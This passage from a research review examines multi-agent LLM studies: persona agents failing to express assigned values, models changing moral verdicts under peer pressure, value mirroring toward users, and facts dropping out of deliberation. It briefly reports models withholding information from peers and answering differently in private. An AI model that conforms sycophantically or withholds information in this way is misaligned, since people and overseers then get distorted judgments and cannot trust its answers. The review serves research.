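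They conjecture that an instruction to persuade activates general habits of argument from training, which displace the assigned values. The agents may also have set those values aside as a tactic. Someone with traditional values who wants to win over a secular partner may well argue in secular terms, and a judge who sees only the arguments would record a failure. Low receptiveness may also have contributed to the failures. Agents low in both persuasiveness and receptiveness also failed more often with GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Their instructions for low receptiveness were to demand evidence and logical consistency, which could sound secular-rational whatever the agent's values.

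Personas with moderate values were especially likely to fail. With GPT-4o, the odds of failing were about one seventh as high for personas assigned Survival as for those in the middle of the survival dimension. With the other two models, they were less than one twentieth as high. An agent arguing about crop prices has little opportunity to show the balance that a respondent can show across ten survey answers.

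Atif and colleagues tested the influence of demographic details by running 82 personas with only their value profiles. Strict instantiation rose from 44.2% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 44.6% to 68.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only from 32.1% to 39% for Gemma-4-E4B. Strict drift was slightly higher than in the main experiment for all three models, but only three, four and seven personas drifted, so the difference may be chance.

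The 82 personas also had a different mix of values from the full sample. Atif and colleagues chose them to cover all nine profiles, and the reported percentages fit ten personas for each profile except Secular/Survival, which had two. Moderates, who fail most often, therefore probably made up a smaller share than in the full sample, which would have raised the scores even if the demographic details had no effect. The new mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because it should have helped Gemma-4-E4B about as much as Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Gemma-4-E4B gained only 7 points. Running the same 82 personas with and without their biographies would show how much the biographies contributed.

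A survey experiment partly supports the idea that values work better than demographics in a prompt. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned individual respondents' answers to the World Values Survey into short descriptions of their values, then had models use them to answer other questions from the survey. For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted the country's average answer better than demographic personas did. But adding nationality to the value descriptions made only a modest difference, so the experiment doesn't show that demographic details suppress values.

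The interference may simply come from asking a model to maintain too many traits at once. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which includes much newer models, found that lighter models and those without a reasoning mode lost more than 25 percentage points when they had to maintain several traits together. GPT-6 Astra partly sustained such combinations. The benchmark's tasks include using websites and desktop software, so its figures don't transfer directly to conversations, but they suggest that the instantiation rates of Atif and colleagues' three models may not hold for current models.

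### Stable individuals in a shifted population

Few agents drifted, yet the population ended up with a very different distribution of values from the one that Atif and colleagues had assigned.

| Profile | Assigned | Final, GPT-4o | Final, Gemini-2.5-Flash | Final, Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional/Survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Balanced/Balanced | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

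The most common shift was from Traditional/Balanced to Traditional/Survival, made by 12.8% of all personas with GPT-4o and more than 20% with each of the other models. Four previously rare profiles also became more common with every model: Balanced/Survival, Secular/Self-Expression, Secular/Balanced and Secular/Survival.

The population's values can shift even when few agents drift, because the two results have different starting points. The drift measure compares an agent's whole history with its first two conversations, while the table compares that history with the profile in the agent's instructions. With Gemma-4-E4B, the Traditional/Survival share rose by about 29 points, but only 6.4% of personas drifted. More than three quarters of the rise must therefore have been in place by the end of the second conversation. These figures suggest that most of the distortion came before the repetition,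 although Atif and colleagues write that repeated interactions distort the distribution of values.

Like stance entropy, the size of a group doesn't show whether its first members kept their values, so the growth of a rare profile isn't necessarily good news for minorities. Without demographic details, Secular/Survival grew from 2.4% to 18.3% of Gemma-4-E4B's personas, or from two agents to fifteen. At least thirteen of the fifteen had started with another profile, and the two original holders could have switched to other profiles.

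The choice of topics may explain part of the shift towards survival values. Most of the 15 topics concern wages, jobs, prices, pensions or other questions of livelihood. An agent that discusses the retirement age will talk about economic security even if its persona favours self-expression, and the judge's instructions list security and stability as signs of survival values. Atif and colleagues compared the style and content of their conversations with those of human discussions, but they did not have the judge label the values in the human discussions. If people with known survey profiles also appeared more survival-oriented than their profiles suggested when they discussed pensions, the measure would be at fault.

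Abels and colleagues found another mismatch between individuals and populations. Their value personas improved the average answer for a country, but the answers remained much less diverse than people's. They corrected this with a formula that spreads out the model's probabilities while keeping the average the same:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) exp(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability of choosing option k, rₖ is that option's place on the answer scale, and qₖ is the corrected probability. Setting T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly, and β is set to preserve the average. The corrected distribution is closer to the human one, including in its less common answers. But the correction changes the probabilities after the model has answered, so a minority position can reappear in the published distribution even if no agent argued for it more strongly.

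### How much happens in the first two conversations

Atif and colleagues take an agent's starting point from its first two conversations because its memory is then almost empty. But during these conversations the agent meets two partners from other cultural backgrounds and is asked at every turn whether to adapt to them. It also enters the second conversation with a summary of the first. If a partner changed the agent's mind in that time, the measure would record a failure to instantiate, even though the agent had expressed its value before abandoning it.

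Some of the evidence makes influence from partners an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. If two partners could move half the agents, the next four should have moved more than a few per cent. GPT-4o's personas also had partners, yet without demographic details they mostly kept their assigned profiles. Partners from many backgrounds should also pull agents in different directions, but the largest movement went the same way in every model. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent could change quickly and then settle, and two partners running on the same model could push each other towards the values that model tends to express.

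To separate these cases, the same judge could label a response that the agent writes to the claim alone, before it learns anything about its partner. Some opening messages in the existing data also came before the partner had written anything, but a single 30-word message is little evidence for placing an agent on two dimensions.

### Human raters and the judge

Two people from different cultural backgrounds labelled 40 of the conversations, and Atif and colleagues compared their labels with those of two candidate judges. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They chose Gemini-3-Flash because its agreement with the human raters was 0.41, compared with 0.10 for GPT-5.2. Social scientists usually want at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.80. Gemini-3-Flash's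 agreement was 0.67 with one rater and 0.35 with the other. Atif and colleagues ask readers to treat their percentages as approximate.

If the judge mislabels agents at random, the measured instantiation rate will fall, because many agents that expressed their assigned values will appear to have failed. These errors may not show up as drift, because the judge labels an agent's first two conversations and its whole history in a single response. If it misreads the early arguments, it is likely to repeat the mistake in the overall label. The two labels also rest on overlapping material, since the first two conversations make up about a third of an average agent's history. An unreliable judge could therefore produce part of the pattern that gives the paper its title, with many failures at the outset and few changes later.

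It probably did not produce the whole effect. The same judge matched 71% of GPT-4o's personas to their profiles after the biographies were removed, and random errors would not place so many personas in Traditional/Survival. But the judge's prompt also contained the participant's details. If those details consisted only of the value profile in the smaller experiment, the judge may have found it easier to repeat the profile. Judging the early and late conversations in separate calls, without revealing the profile or the order, would remove both problems.

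*MicroVerse* (2026) measures agents' values more directly by letting each agent revise a written profile of its values, moral boundaries and goals, which the simulation saves at fixed intervals. Comparing the saved versions shows when an agent changed its description of itself. But an agent can argue from other values without revising its profile, so researchers would also have to examine its arguments.

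## How far peers move an agent's values: moral debates and ValueFlow

Atif and colleagues found little drift, but they kept reminding agents of their assigned values in the prompts, and each agent spoke with one partner at a time. Two other research teams, in their main experiments, assigned no values to the agents whose reactions they measured. They started with the verdict or value a model expressed by default, showed the model what other agents wrote, and numerically estimated how much those agents influenced it.

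### Verdicts on 1,000 Reddit disputes

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,000 of these posts in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, whose latest version is titled *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most, measured by the entropy of their verdicts. The models had to explain their own verdicts, which could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or state that more information was needed.

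In the parallel format, two models answer at the same time. If they agree, the debate ends. Otherwise each model reads the other's verdict and explanation, and both answer again, for at most four rounds. The instructions make the correct verdict the top priority and warn against switching to an incorrect one just to agree.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
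|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The three outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

Sachdeva and van Nuenen define the revision rates in the last column as shares of all disputes, including the majority in which the models agreed at once. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts much more often in disputes where the models initially disagreed. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed in 339 disputes and later agreed in 245 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 31, so Claude must have changed its own in at least 214, or 63% of the 339. By the same reasoning, Gemini changed its verdict in at least 61% of its initial disagreements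 with GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts and the author in about 4%. Gemini blamed the author in about a third of its first verdicts. In debates with GPT-4.1, Gemini's most common change was a complete reversal, from blaming the author to blaming the other party. Claude's most common change was milder, from blaming both sides to clearing the author. The verdicts after debates with GPT-4.1 therefore looked much like GPT-4.1's own.

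A debate between two models has no minority, because each side of a disagreement has only one model. But it shows that a position can prevail without having more supporters, because the model that holds it is less likely to change its position than the other model.

Instructions also affect how often models change their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the parallel debates with a prompt that made agreement as important as the correct verdict. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. The share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini but rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.9%, for Claude and Gemini. Because both models answer at once, they can swap verdicts in the same round and still disagree, as some pairs did.

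### Separating inertia from conformity

A model may keep its verdict because it tends to repeat itself or because nobody has pulled it away. To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a logistic regression that gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α·S + γ₁·N₁ + γ₂·N₂

A higher score means the model is more likely to choose v. The term θ is the model's general leaning towards v, and φ is how strongly the dispute favours v. S is 1 if the model gave v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. N₁ counts how often v appeared in earlier rounds, and N₂ counts the agents that have already given v in the current round. The coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity to the earlier and current verdicts, respectively.

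In parallel debates N₂ is always zero, since nobody has spoken yet in the current round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen therefore also ran debates in which the models spoke in turn, and fitted the formula to all the debates together. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a verdict:

| Model | Gave the verdict in the previous round | Verdict appeared once in earlier rounds | One agent gave it earlier in this round |
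|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | × 8.27 | × 1.29 | × 8.68 |
| Claude | × 4.49 | × 1.47 | × 1.05 |
| Gemini | × 2.83 | × 1.01 | × 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 is thus both the most rigid and the most conformist of the three models, depending on when it hears the other side. Suppose, for example, that a model must choose between its own previous verdict and one rival verdict, that it would otherwise find both equally plausible, and that earlier rounds favour neither. If no agent has spoken in the current round, the coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 keeps its verdict 89% of the time, Claude 82% and Gemini 74%. If one agent has just given the rival verdict, the figures are 49%, 81% and 35%. If two agents have, they are 10%, 80% and 9%.

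A lone dissenter that speaks last in a group of three faces two opponents. On these estimates, Claude would usually hold out in that position, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini would nearly always give in. These are rough estimates rather than measured survival rates, because they extend the formula to a situation that makes up only part of the data.

An extended version of the formula, which fitted the data better, adds a term for when another agent gives the same verdict the model gave previously. The term was positive for every model, so support from another agent makes a model more likely to keep its verdict than the separate effects of inertia and conformity would. A dissenter with one ally is therefore considerably more likely to keep its verdict than a dissenter alone.

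Gemini changed its verdict in a third or more of its parallel debates, yet verdicts from earlier rounds had almost no influence on it (× 1.01). The term for each dispute may absorb some of that influence, since it reflects all the models' verdicts. Gemini may also be less steady, so some of its changes might have happened without any peer. When it judged the same posts alone, under a differently worded prompt, its verdict matched its first verdict in the debates only 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 85% to 87% for GPT-4.1.

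### Speaking order and the three-model debates

When models debate in turns, the second speaker reads the first's verdict before stating its own. With Claude first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66% when both answered in parallel. Gemini agreed immediately in roughly 90% of debates when it went second to either model, up from about 53% in parallel. So in roughly one dispute in three, Gemini would have stated a different verdict had it answered in parallel. The transcript of a debate in turns doesn't include that verdict, so revision rates don't count its loss.

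When Claude answered after GPT-4.1, by contrast, only 40% of debates ended in the first round, fewer than when neither model could see the other's answer. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree with it.

Only the debates with all three models can produce a minority, because they can split two to one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had the models speak in turn, in every possible order, and nearly all the debates ended in agreement. When Claude opened, almost 90% ended after one round. When GPT-4.1 opened and Claude spoke last, more than 70% of disputes ended with a verdict blaming the other party, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

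In one published transcript, Gemini gradually abandons a verdict that it alone held. The dispute concerns a British man of 28 who refuses to spend the couple's house savings on a trip to Disneyland in Florida, which his girlfriend calls a dealbreaker. Gemini answers first and blames the girlfriend. Claude blames nobody, on the grounds that the two want different things, and GPT-4.1 says that it agrees with Claude. In the second round Gemini still blames the girlfriend and writes that she is holding the relationship hostage. In the third it blames both partners, a verdict that no other agent has given. In the fourth it joins the majority and describes the quarrel as an incompatibility of values and priorities, as Claude had from the start.

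Gemini may have been persuaded, since its reply includes the others' point that the girlfriend was open about her wishes. But the reply also describes Gemini as "reverting" to the verdict that nobody is at fault, which it had never given before, so its account of the change is hard to rely on.

The near-universal agreement suggests that few minority verdicts lasted to the end, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen do not report how many two-to-one splits ended with the lone model adopting the majority verdict. Even that count would be hard to interpret, because speaking order affects which model is in the minority. GPT-4.1 might have sided with Gemini about Disneyland if it had not read Claude's answer first. If all three models first answered without seeing each other's verdicts, speaking order could not affect their starting positions.

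### Value labels and inheritance

A model can change its verdict without changing its values, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen also labelled the values in each explanation. They started with the taxonomy in *Values in the Wild* (2025), which contains more than 3,000 values found in real conversations with Claude, and narrowed it to 48 that matter in everyday quarrels. Gemini 2.5 Flash then assigned up to five of these to each explanation. It had to choose values used to decide who was at fault and ignore those that came up only in replies to the other model.

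GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more often to empathy and constructive dialogue. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared pairs of explanations using the Jaccard index, which is the number of values found in both explanations divided by the number found in at least one. For example, two explanations that contain five values each and share three contain seven different values in total, so they score 3/7, or 0.43.

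The overlap was greater when models agreed on the verdict. It also rose during debates that began in disagreement, much more so if the models eventually agreed:

| Pair | Ended in agreement: first round → last | Stayed apart: first round → last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.345 → 0.453 | 0.286 → 0.304 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.268 → 0.431 | 0.269 → 0.305 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.274 → 0.418 | 0.229 → 0.270 |

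Models that agreed in the first round, before reading anything from each other, had about as much overlap in their explanations as models that agreed after debate. The published averages imply a first-round overlap of roughly 0.50 for Claude and GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The overlap after debate is therefore weak evidence that models adopt each other's values. A model that switches to clearing the author of blame will probably pick up labels such as the author's boundaries or autonomy, even if its priorities are the same as before.

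Sachdeva and van Nuenen call a value inherited if a model invokes it after changing its verdict, and the model's opponent, but not the model itself, invoked it in the first round. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 most often inherited empathy and understanding from Claude. It inherited no values from Gemini to a statistically significant degree, but it changed its verdict only six times in debates with Gemini. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat inherited values as a proxy for the most convincing ones, but they may instead be the values that best suit the new verdict.

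Single labels are also rather unstable. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations twice, its two sets had an average overlap of 0.64, or about four shared values out of five. Its labels had an average overlap of 0.55 with GPT-5's and 0.53 with those of one author, who labelled 100 explanations by hand. A value can therefore appear "inherited" because the judge happened to choose it the second time. The rise in average overlap is more reliable, because it also appeared when GPT-5 did the labelling.

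### Beta: the pull of peers on a single value

In the moral debates, disagreements arise on their own, but *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) creates them and controls their size. It uses the 56 values of the Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that covers values such as equality, wealth and respect for tradition. The researchers wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value. Answering "yes" endorses the value in seven of them, and answering "no" endorses it in the other three. An LLM judge rates every answer from 0 to 10, and the average is the agent's score for that value.

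A target agent reads the answers of five peers to a question and then gives its own in no more than 50 words. Some of the peers have instructions to embrace the value or reject it completely. If the target normally scores below 6, these peers push it upwards, and otherwise they push it down. By varying the strength of the push, Liu and colleagues obtain pairs of numbers, the peers' average score x̄ and the target's score y, and fit a straight line through them:

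y = βx̄ + c

The slope β, which they call susceptibility, is the number of points by which the target moves when its peers' average moves by one. At β = 0 the target ignores its peers, and at β = 1 it moves as far as they do. With β = 0.6, a fall of 5 points in the peers' average, say from 8 to 3, lowers the target's score by 3 points, from 8 to 5. The average over all 56 values varied nearly twofold between models:

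| Model | Mean β | Effect of a 5-point fall among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.605 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 | −2.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.452 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 | −1.6 |

β describes how easily an agent holding a minority value gives way to its peers. If an agent endorses a value at 8, its peers also average 8, and the peers' average then drops to 0, an agent on Llama-3.3-70B would fall to 5.4 on the fitted line and still lean towards the value. An agent on Gemma3-27B would fall to 3.2 and lean against it.

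The differences between values are even larger. On Qwen3-8B, β was about 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns, but some values were below 0.3. Liu and colleagues also averaged β within Schwartz's ten groups of related values, for this one model:

| Group of values | Mean β |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.700 |
| Tradition | 0.679 |
| Achievement | 0.632 |
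| Security | 0.624 |
| Self-direction | 0.617 |
| Power | 0.601 |
| Conformity | 0.483 |
| Benevolence | 0.473 |
| Universalism | 0.424 |
| Hedonism | 0.424 |

Liu and colleagues explain the low figures for benevolence and universalism by saying that most people share these values, which makes the values resistant to pressure. This doesn't fit social power well, though it is one of the least movable single values. A model might hold firm on social power because training left it consistently opposed to dominating others. Small differences in the table mean little, because when Liu and colleagues estimated β again with new questions, the ranking of the 56 values correlated with the original at only 0.60. An agent that defends safety and one that defends personal freedom would be about equally easy to move.

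### What else moves the slope

Confident language by itself has some effect on the target's score. In a test on ten values, Liu and colleagues replaced the extreme peers with peers that spoke very assertively but had no instructions about the value. The target's score varied by 1.94 points on average, compared with 6.12 when the peers argued for or against the value. About two thirds of the movement came from what the peers said about the value, and up to a third from their assertive tone.

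Peers influence an agent more when they seem to have different backgrounds. β was higher when each of the five peers answered as someone from a different country and field than when all five shared one background, although the peers' average score was about the same in both cases. So a majority that looks diverse would put more pressure on a dissenter, even if a single model wrote all its answers.

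The prompt also invites some movement, because it tells the target to examine the other agents' answers and give an "updated" one. The target has not given an earlier answer of its own. In the Reddit debates, GPT-4.1 gave way far more readily when it saw a verdict before giving its own, so β might be lower for agents that had already written down an answer.

The effect of peer disagreement may not be linear either. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told models what percentage of their peers disagreed with them on a yes-or-no question and asked for a final answer. The response followed an S-shaped curve, with little change under low pressure, a sharp shift at a threshold and little further change after that. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could shift when the dissenters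 were a minority. In a group of seven split five to two, each minority agent faces disagreement from five of its six peers, or 83%, above both thresholds. Each majority agent faces disagreement from two of six, or 33%, which might be enough for the minority to change some majority agents' answers if they run on GPT-4o-mini.

The two results are compatible if each of the ten questions has its own threshold. The answers then flip one after another as the pressure grows, and their average declines gradually, so a roughly straight line for the value as a whole can hide sudden reversals on individual questions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that moving a model from "yes" to "no" takes a different amount of pressure than moving it the other way. Since *ValueFlow* pushes some values up and others down, the direction of the push may explain part of the difference in β between values.

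### How far a lone holder's value travels

A minority agent can also influence others, and *ValueFlow* measures this with a second quantity, system susceptibility. Liu and colleagues push a single agent in a network towards one extreme of a value and observe the agents that produce the final output:

SS = (1/|O|) Σ |y_pert − y_base| / Δ

The sum runs over O, the set of output agents, and |O| is their number. For each agent, y_base is its score without the push and y_pert is its score with it. Δ is the size of the push. If the push is 8 points and two output agents shift by 1.6 and 0.8 points, the shifts are 20% and 10% of the push, so SS is their average, 0.15.

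Liu and colleagues tested six network shapes with Qwen3-8B agents. In a chain, each agent reads the previous agent's answer. A star has a central hub, and in layered networks each agent reads every answer from the layer before it. In the averages below, Δ is the shift that the push actually produced in the targeted agent.

| Network | Mean SS |
|---|---|
| Mesh | 0.212 |
| Chain | 0.160 |
| Star | 0.133 |
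| Fully connected layers | 0.124 |
| Fully connected layers, second version | 0.112 |
| Tree | 0.109 |

On average, 11% to 21% of a single agent's shift reached the output. At an SS of 0.124, a shift of 8 points in one agent moves the output by about 1 point, which would rarely turn rejection of a value into endorsement. The networks have 4 to 11 agents, so Liu and colleagues warn against comparing network shapes directly. Within each network, pushing an agent had more effect if the agent was central or its answers could reach many outputs. It had less effect if the agent read many other agents' answers, which diluted the push.

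The average can also hide a large local effect. In a further set of 60 tests, the most affected output agent shifted 2.4 times as much as the average one. SS also uses absolute differences, so it rises equally whether an output moves towards the lone agent's value or away from it. It therefore measures influence, and measuring whether the value survives in the outcome would require a signed version.

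A shift lasts through more layers when β is higher. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues pushed all five agents in the first layer of a network and left the later layers alone. If the straight-line formula held exactly, each layer would pass on a share β of the shift. Three layers later, 94% would remain for a value with β = 0.98, 21% for one with β = 0.59 and 2% for one with β = 0.28. The measured scores followed the same pattern. The shift persisted for the most movable value, while the least movable quickly returned to normal.

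A high β makes a lone holder of a value easy to convert, but it also makes the other agents receptive to the holder's view. A low β has the opposite effects. Finding out which effect dominates would require putting a committed minority into a network and measuring both its retention and its influence, but *ValueFlow* measures these in separate experiments.

An agent's position in a workflow can matter more than how many agents share its value. Liu and colleagues built a three-agent writing chain on Qwen3-8B, in which a planner outlines an opinion piece, a drafter writes it and a reviser polishes it. Only the planner had instructions to hold a particular value. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judge gave the final text 6.89 for detachment and 7.00 for national security, compared with 3.00 and 4.00 without the instructions. The planner's value thus reached the final text almost undiminished. But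 the drafter and reviser had to develop the outline and had no reason to oppose it, so the result shows the advantage of writing first and doesn't test whether a minority value survives an argument.

### A changed value or the other side's vocabulary

The writing chain also shows that a text's value score can reveal little about the agent that wrote it. The drafter's text scored 7.00 for detachment because it followed an outline that praised detachment from material success. That score isn't evidence that the drafter had come to value detachment. Agents in a debate have more freedom than a drafter, but they too respond to text that already contains the other side's terms.

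Models adopt such terms easily. *Values in the Wild* reports that Claude expressed the same values as the user ("value mirroring") in 20.1% of conversations where it strongly supported the user, and rarely where it resisted. Instructions have a similar effect. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to emphasise empathy, the share of GPT-4.1's messages to Claude labelled "Empathy and understanding" rose from 26% to 49%. An agent may also borrow the majority's terms as a tactic, as Atif and colleagues' persuasive personas may have done.

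Liu and colleagues limit their claim to expressed values and leave a model's internal values to other methods. Their judge seems adequate for this purpose, since its scores correlated at 0.83 with human raters' scores on 224 answers. The problem is the design, because the peers answer the same question as the target, so the target can raise or lower its score by repeating what it has just read.

A transfer test would measure a change in values more directly. After a debate about the Disneyland trip, an experimenter could leave the transcript in each agent's context and ask about an unrelated quarrel in which the same values conflict, such as one between flatmates over a loan. If Gemini had come to give more weight to each person's freedom to set their own priorities, its judgement of the flatmates should shift in that direction compared with the one it gives without a debate. If it had only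 adopted Claude's description of the couple, the two judgements should match.

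## Positions and the facts behind them: DelibTrace

Agents can hold a position to the end of a debate while the facts supporting it drop out of the discussion. For example, two agents may still favour deregulation in the last round, but if no one still mentions how few homes the city approves each year, a reader can see that they dissented but not why. Wan and colleagues built a framework called DelibTrace that tracks both these facts and the yes-or-no stances of the agents that state them. They report that discussion erased up to 72% of the most important facts while the agents' stances converged, a combination they call the deliberative illusion.

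The design borrows from the hidden-profile experiments of social psychology, in which each member of a group knows something the others don't, and the group can find the best choice only by pooling what its members know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups discussed information everyone had much more than information only one member had. A minority whose case rests on facts that only it knows is therefore at a disadvantage even before anyone disagrees with it.

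### How a case works

The 710 ethics cases come from the "Am I the Asshole" forum, and the question is always "Is the author wrong?" For each of the 1,044 news cases, GPT-5 wrote a contentious yes-or-no question from an article. GPT-5 also split every background text into atomic facts, short statements that each make one verifiable claim. It merged and pruned these, then marked as critical any fact that could influence the answer. Ethics cases average 11.8 facts, 7.6 of them critical, and news cases average 15.8, 8.2 of them critical.

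GPT-5 then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each meant to resemble what one person might know. Every fact is in at least one set, and no set contains them all. Each agent receives one set and a stance, yes or no, and writes an opening post that must mention all its facts. In each of three rounds, it reads other agents' posts and writes a new paragraph. It is told to keep its known facts "as much as possible" but may change its view. In a fully connected network it reads every other agent's posts, while in a binary tree or a chain it reads only its neighbours' posts. After each round, GPT-5 labels every agent's stance and lists the facts that its paragraph fully expresses.

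In the main runs, all agents in a group used the same model: GPT-4.1 or the lighter "flash" version of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5.

### Two retention scores

Both scores use the Jaccard index J again, this time to compare sets of facts:

System retention = J(∪Bᵢ, ∪B̂ᵢ)

Agent retention = (1/N) Σ J(Bᵢ, B̂ᵢ)

Bᵢ is the set of facts given to agent i, B̂ᵢ is the set that the judge finds in its latest paragraph, and N is the number of agents. Since the agents' sets together cover every fact, system retention is simply the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions. For critical facts it was between 0.998 and 1.00 before the discussion. After three rounds it had fallen to these values:

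| Model | Ethics: full | Ethics: tree | Ethics: chain | News: full | News: tree | News: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.465 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.273 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

In the worst case, GPT-4.1 agents in a chain still mentioned about two of a news story's eight critical facts, while Qwen 3.5 agents mentioned nearly six. The headline figure of a 72% loss is for GPT-4.1 on news, and the other two models lost between 22% and 38%.

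Every model lost more on news cases than on ethics cases, which may be partly due to how the facts were distributed. The four sets in a news case contain about 20 facts counting repeats, but only 15.8 distinct ones on average, so at least 70% of the facts appear in only one set. In an ethics case, each fact appears in two sets on average. A fact that appears in only one set is more easily lost because fewer agents have to omit it for it to disappear.

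### When pooling looks like loss

Agent retention fell much further, from above 0.93 for critical facts to between 0.12 and 0.39. But this score also drops when an agent learns new facts. An agent that keeps all five of its facts and learns five from the others scores 0.5, because its original and final sets share five of ten facts. An agent that forgets three of its six facts and learns nothing gets the same score.

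In the best possible discussion, every agent would state every critical fact, but agent retention would then be only about 0.57 on ethics and 0.46 on news, based on average set sizes. Qwen 3.5 scored slightly above that level on news, at 0.487, after one round in the tree. Reporting the share of its own facts that an agent keeps separately from the number it adopts from others would remove the ambiguity.

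A published example shows both effects. The author of a Reddit post has paid for a trip abroad with a boyfriend whose passport expired long ago. After several reminders, the author plans to say nothing more and, if necessary, travel alone. Agent 6, on GPT-4.1, begins with the stance that the author is wrong:

| Stage | Facts that Agent 6 states | Agent retention |
|---|---|---|
| Opening post | 1, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
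| Round 1 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Rounds 2 and 3 | 5, 8, 9 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Agent 6 keeps two of its six facts, or 33%, and its score is lower than that only because the metric penalizes it for also picking up fact 8. Most of its decline therefore comes from losing facts. The same is true of most of the general decline, since system retention doesn't penalize added facts and still fell for every model.

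### Left out or forgotten

An agent in a discussion doesn't necessarily restate in full every fact it uses. In the first round, Agent 6 no longer gave the passport's expiry date, but it did refer to "how long his passport's been expired for". A judge that rejects partial statements could well count this as an omission, although the agent is still using the fact.

The models also differ in how much they write. When Wan and colleagues asked each to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 86.6 words, Qwen 3.5 averaged 133.3 and Gemini 3 averaged 145.7. GPT-4.1's large loss may therefore be partly due to its brevity. Gemini 3 wrote the longest descriptions but kept fewer facts in discussion than Qwen 3.5, so length isn't the whole explanation.

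In DelibTrace, however, a fact that agents omit can soon be lost. The prompt for each later round contains the question, the agent's own last paragraph and the paragraphs of the agents it can read, but not the facts it started with. An agent cannot recover a fact that is missing from all of those paragraphs. This is a harsh test, because an agent that speaks for somebody would normally keep its brief at hand. If the facts stayed in the prompt, the experimenter could ask each agent after the last round for everything relevant that it knows, then compare that list with its final paragraph to find what it still knew but had left out. The list would still need careful interpretation. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) notes that language models withhold information their peers lack and answer differently in private, and it does not treat private answers as true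 beliefs.

In a comparison condition, GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their posts three times without seeing anyone else's. The share of critical facts the system kept on news fell by 19.2 percentage points, against 67.8 points in full discussion, so repeated rewriting explains at most about 28% of the loss. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to agents responding to, summarising and aligning with one another. Lack of space could also cause this, because an agent that has to discuss several other views in one paragraph has less room for its own evidence. Runs with longer replies would separate these causes.

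### Which facts are critical, and to whom

Three people checked GPT-5's labels by choosing which of two facts was critical to an issue. They matched GPT-5 in 76.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their agreement with one another was 0.541, lower than when they identified the facts a text mentions (0.789) or its stance (0.947).

The low figure is unsurprising on questions of value, because people who rank values differently will often disagree about which facts matter. In the passport quarrel, someone who values independence may find the earlier reminders decisive, while someone who values mutual care may point to the money the couple has already spent. GPT-5 writes one list of facts for everyone, so the list might omit a fact that a minority's case depends on. The facts also aren't labeled by the side they support, so DelibTrace can show that a third of the evidence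 survived, but not whether the minority's evidence disappeared faster than the majority's.

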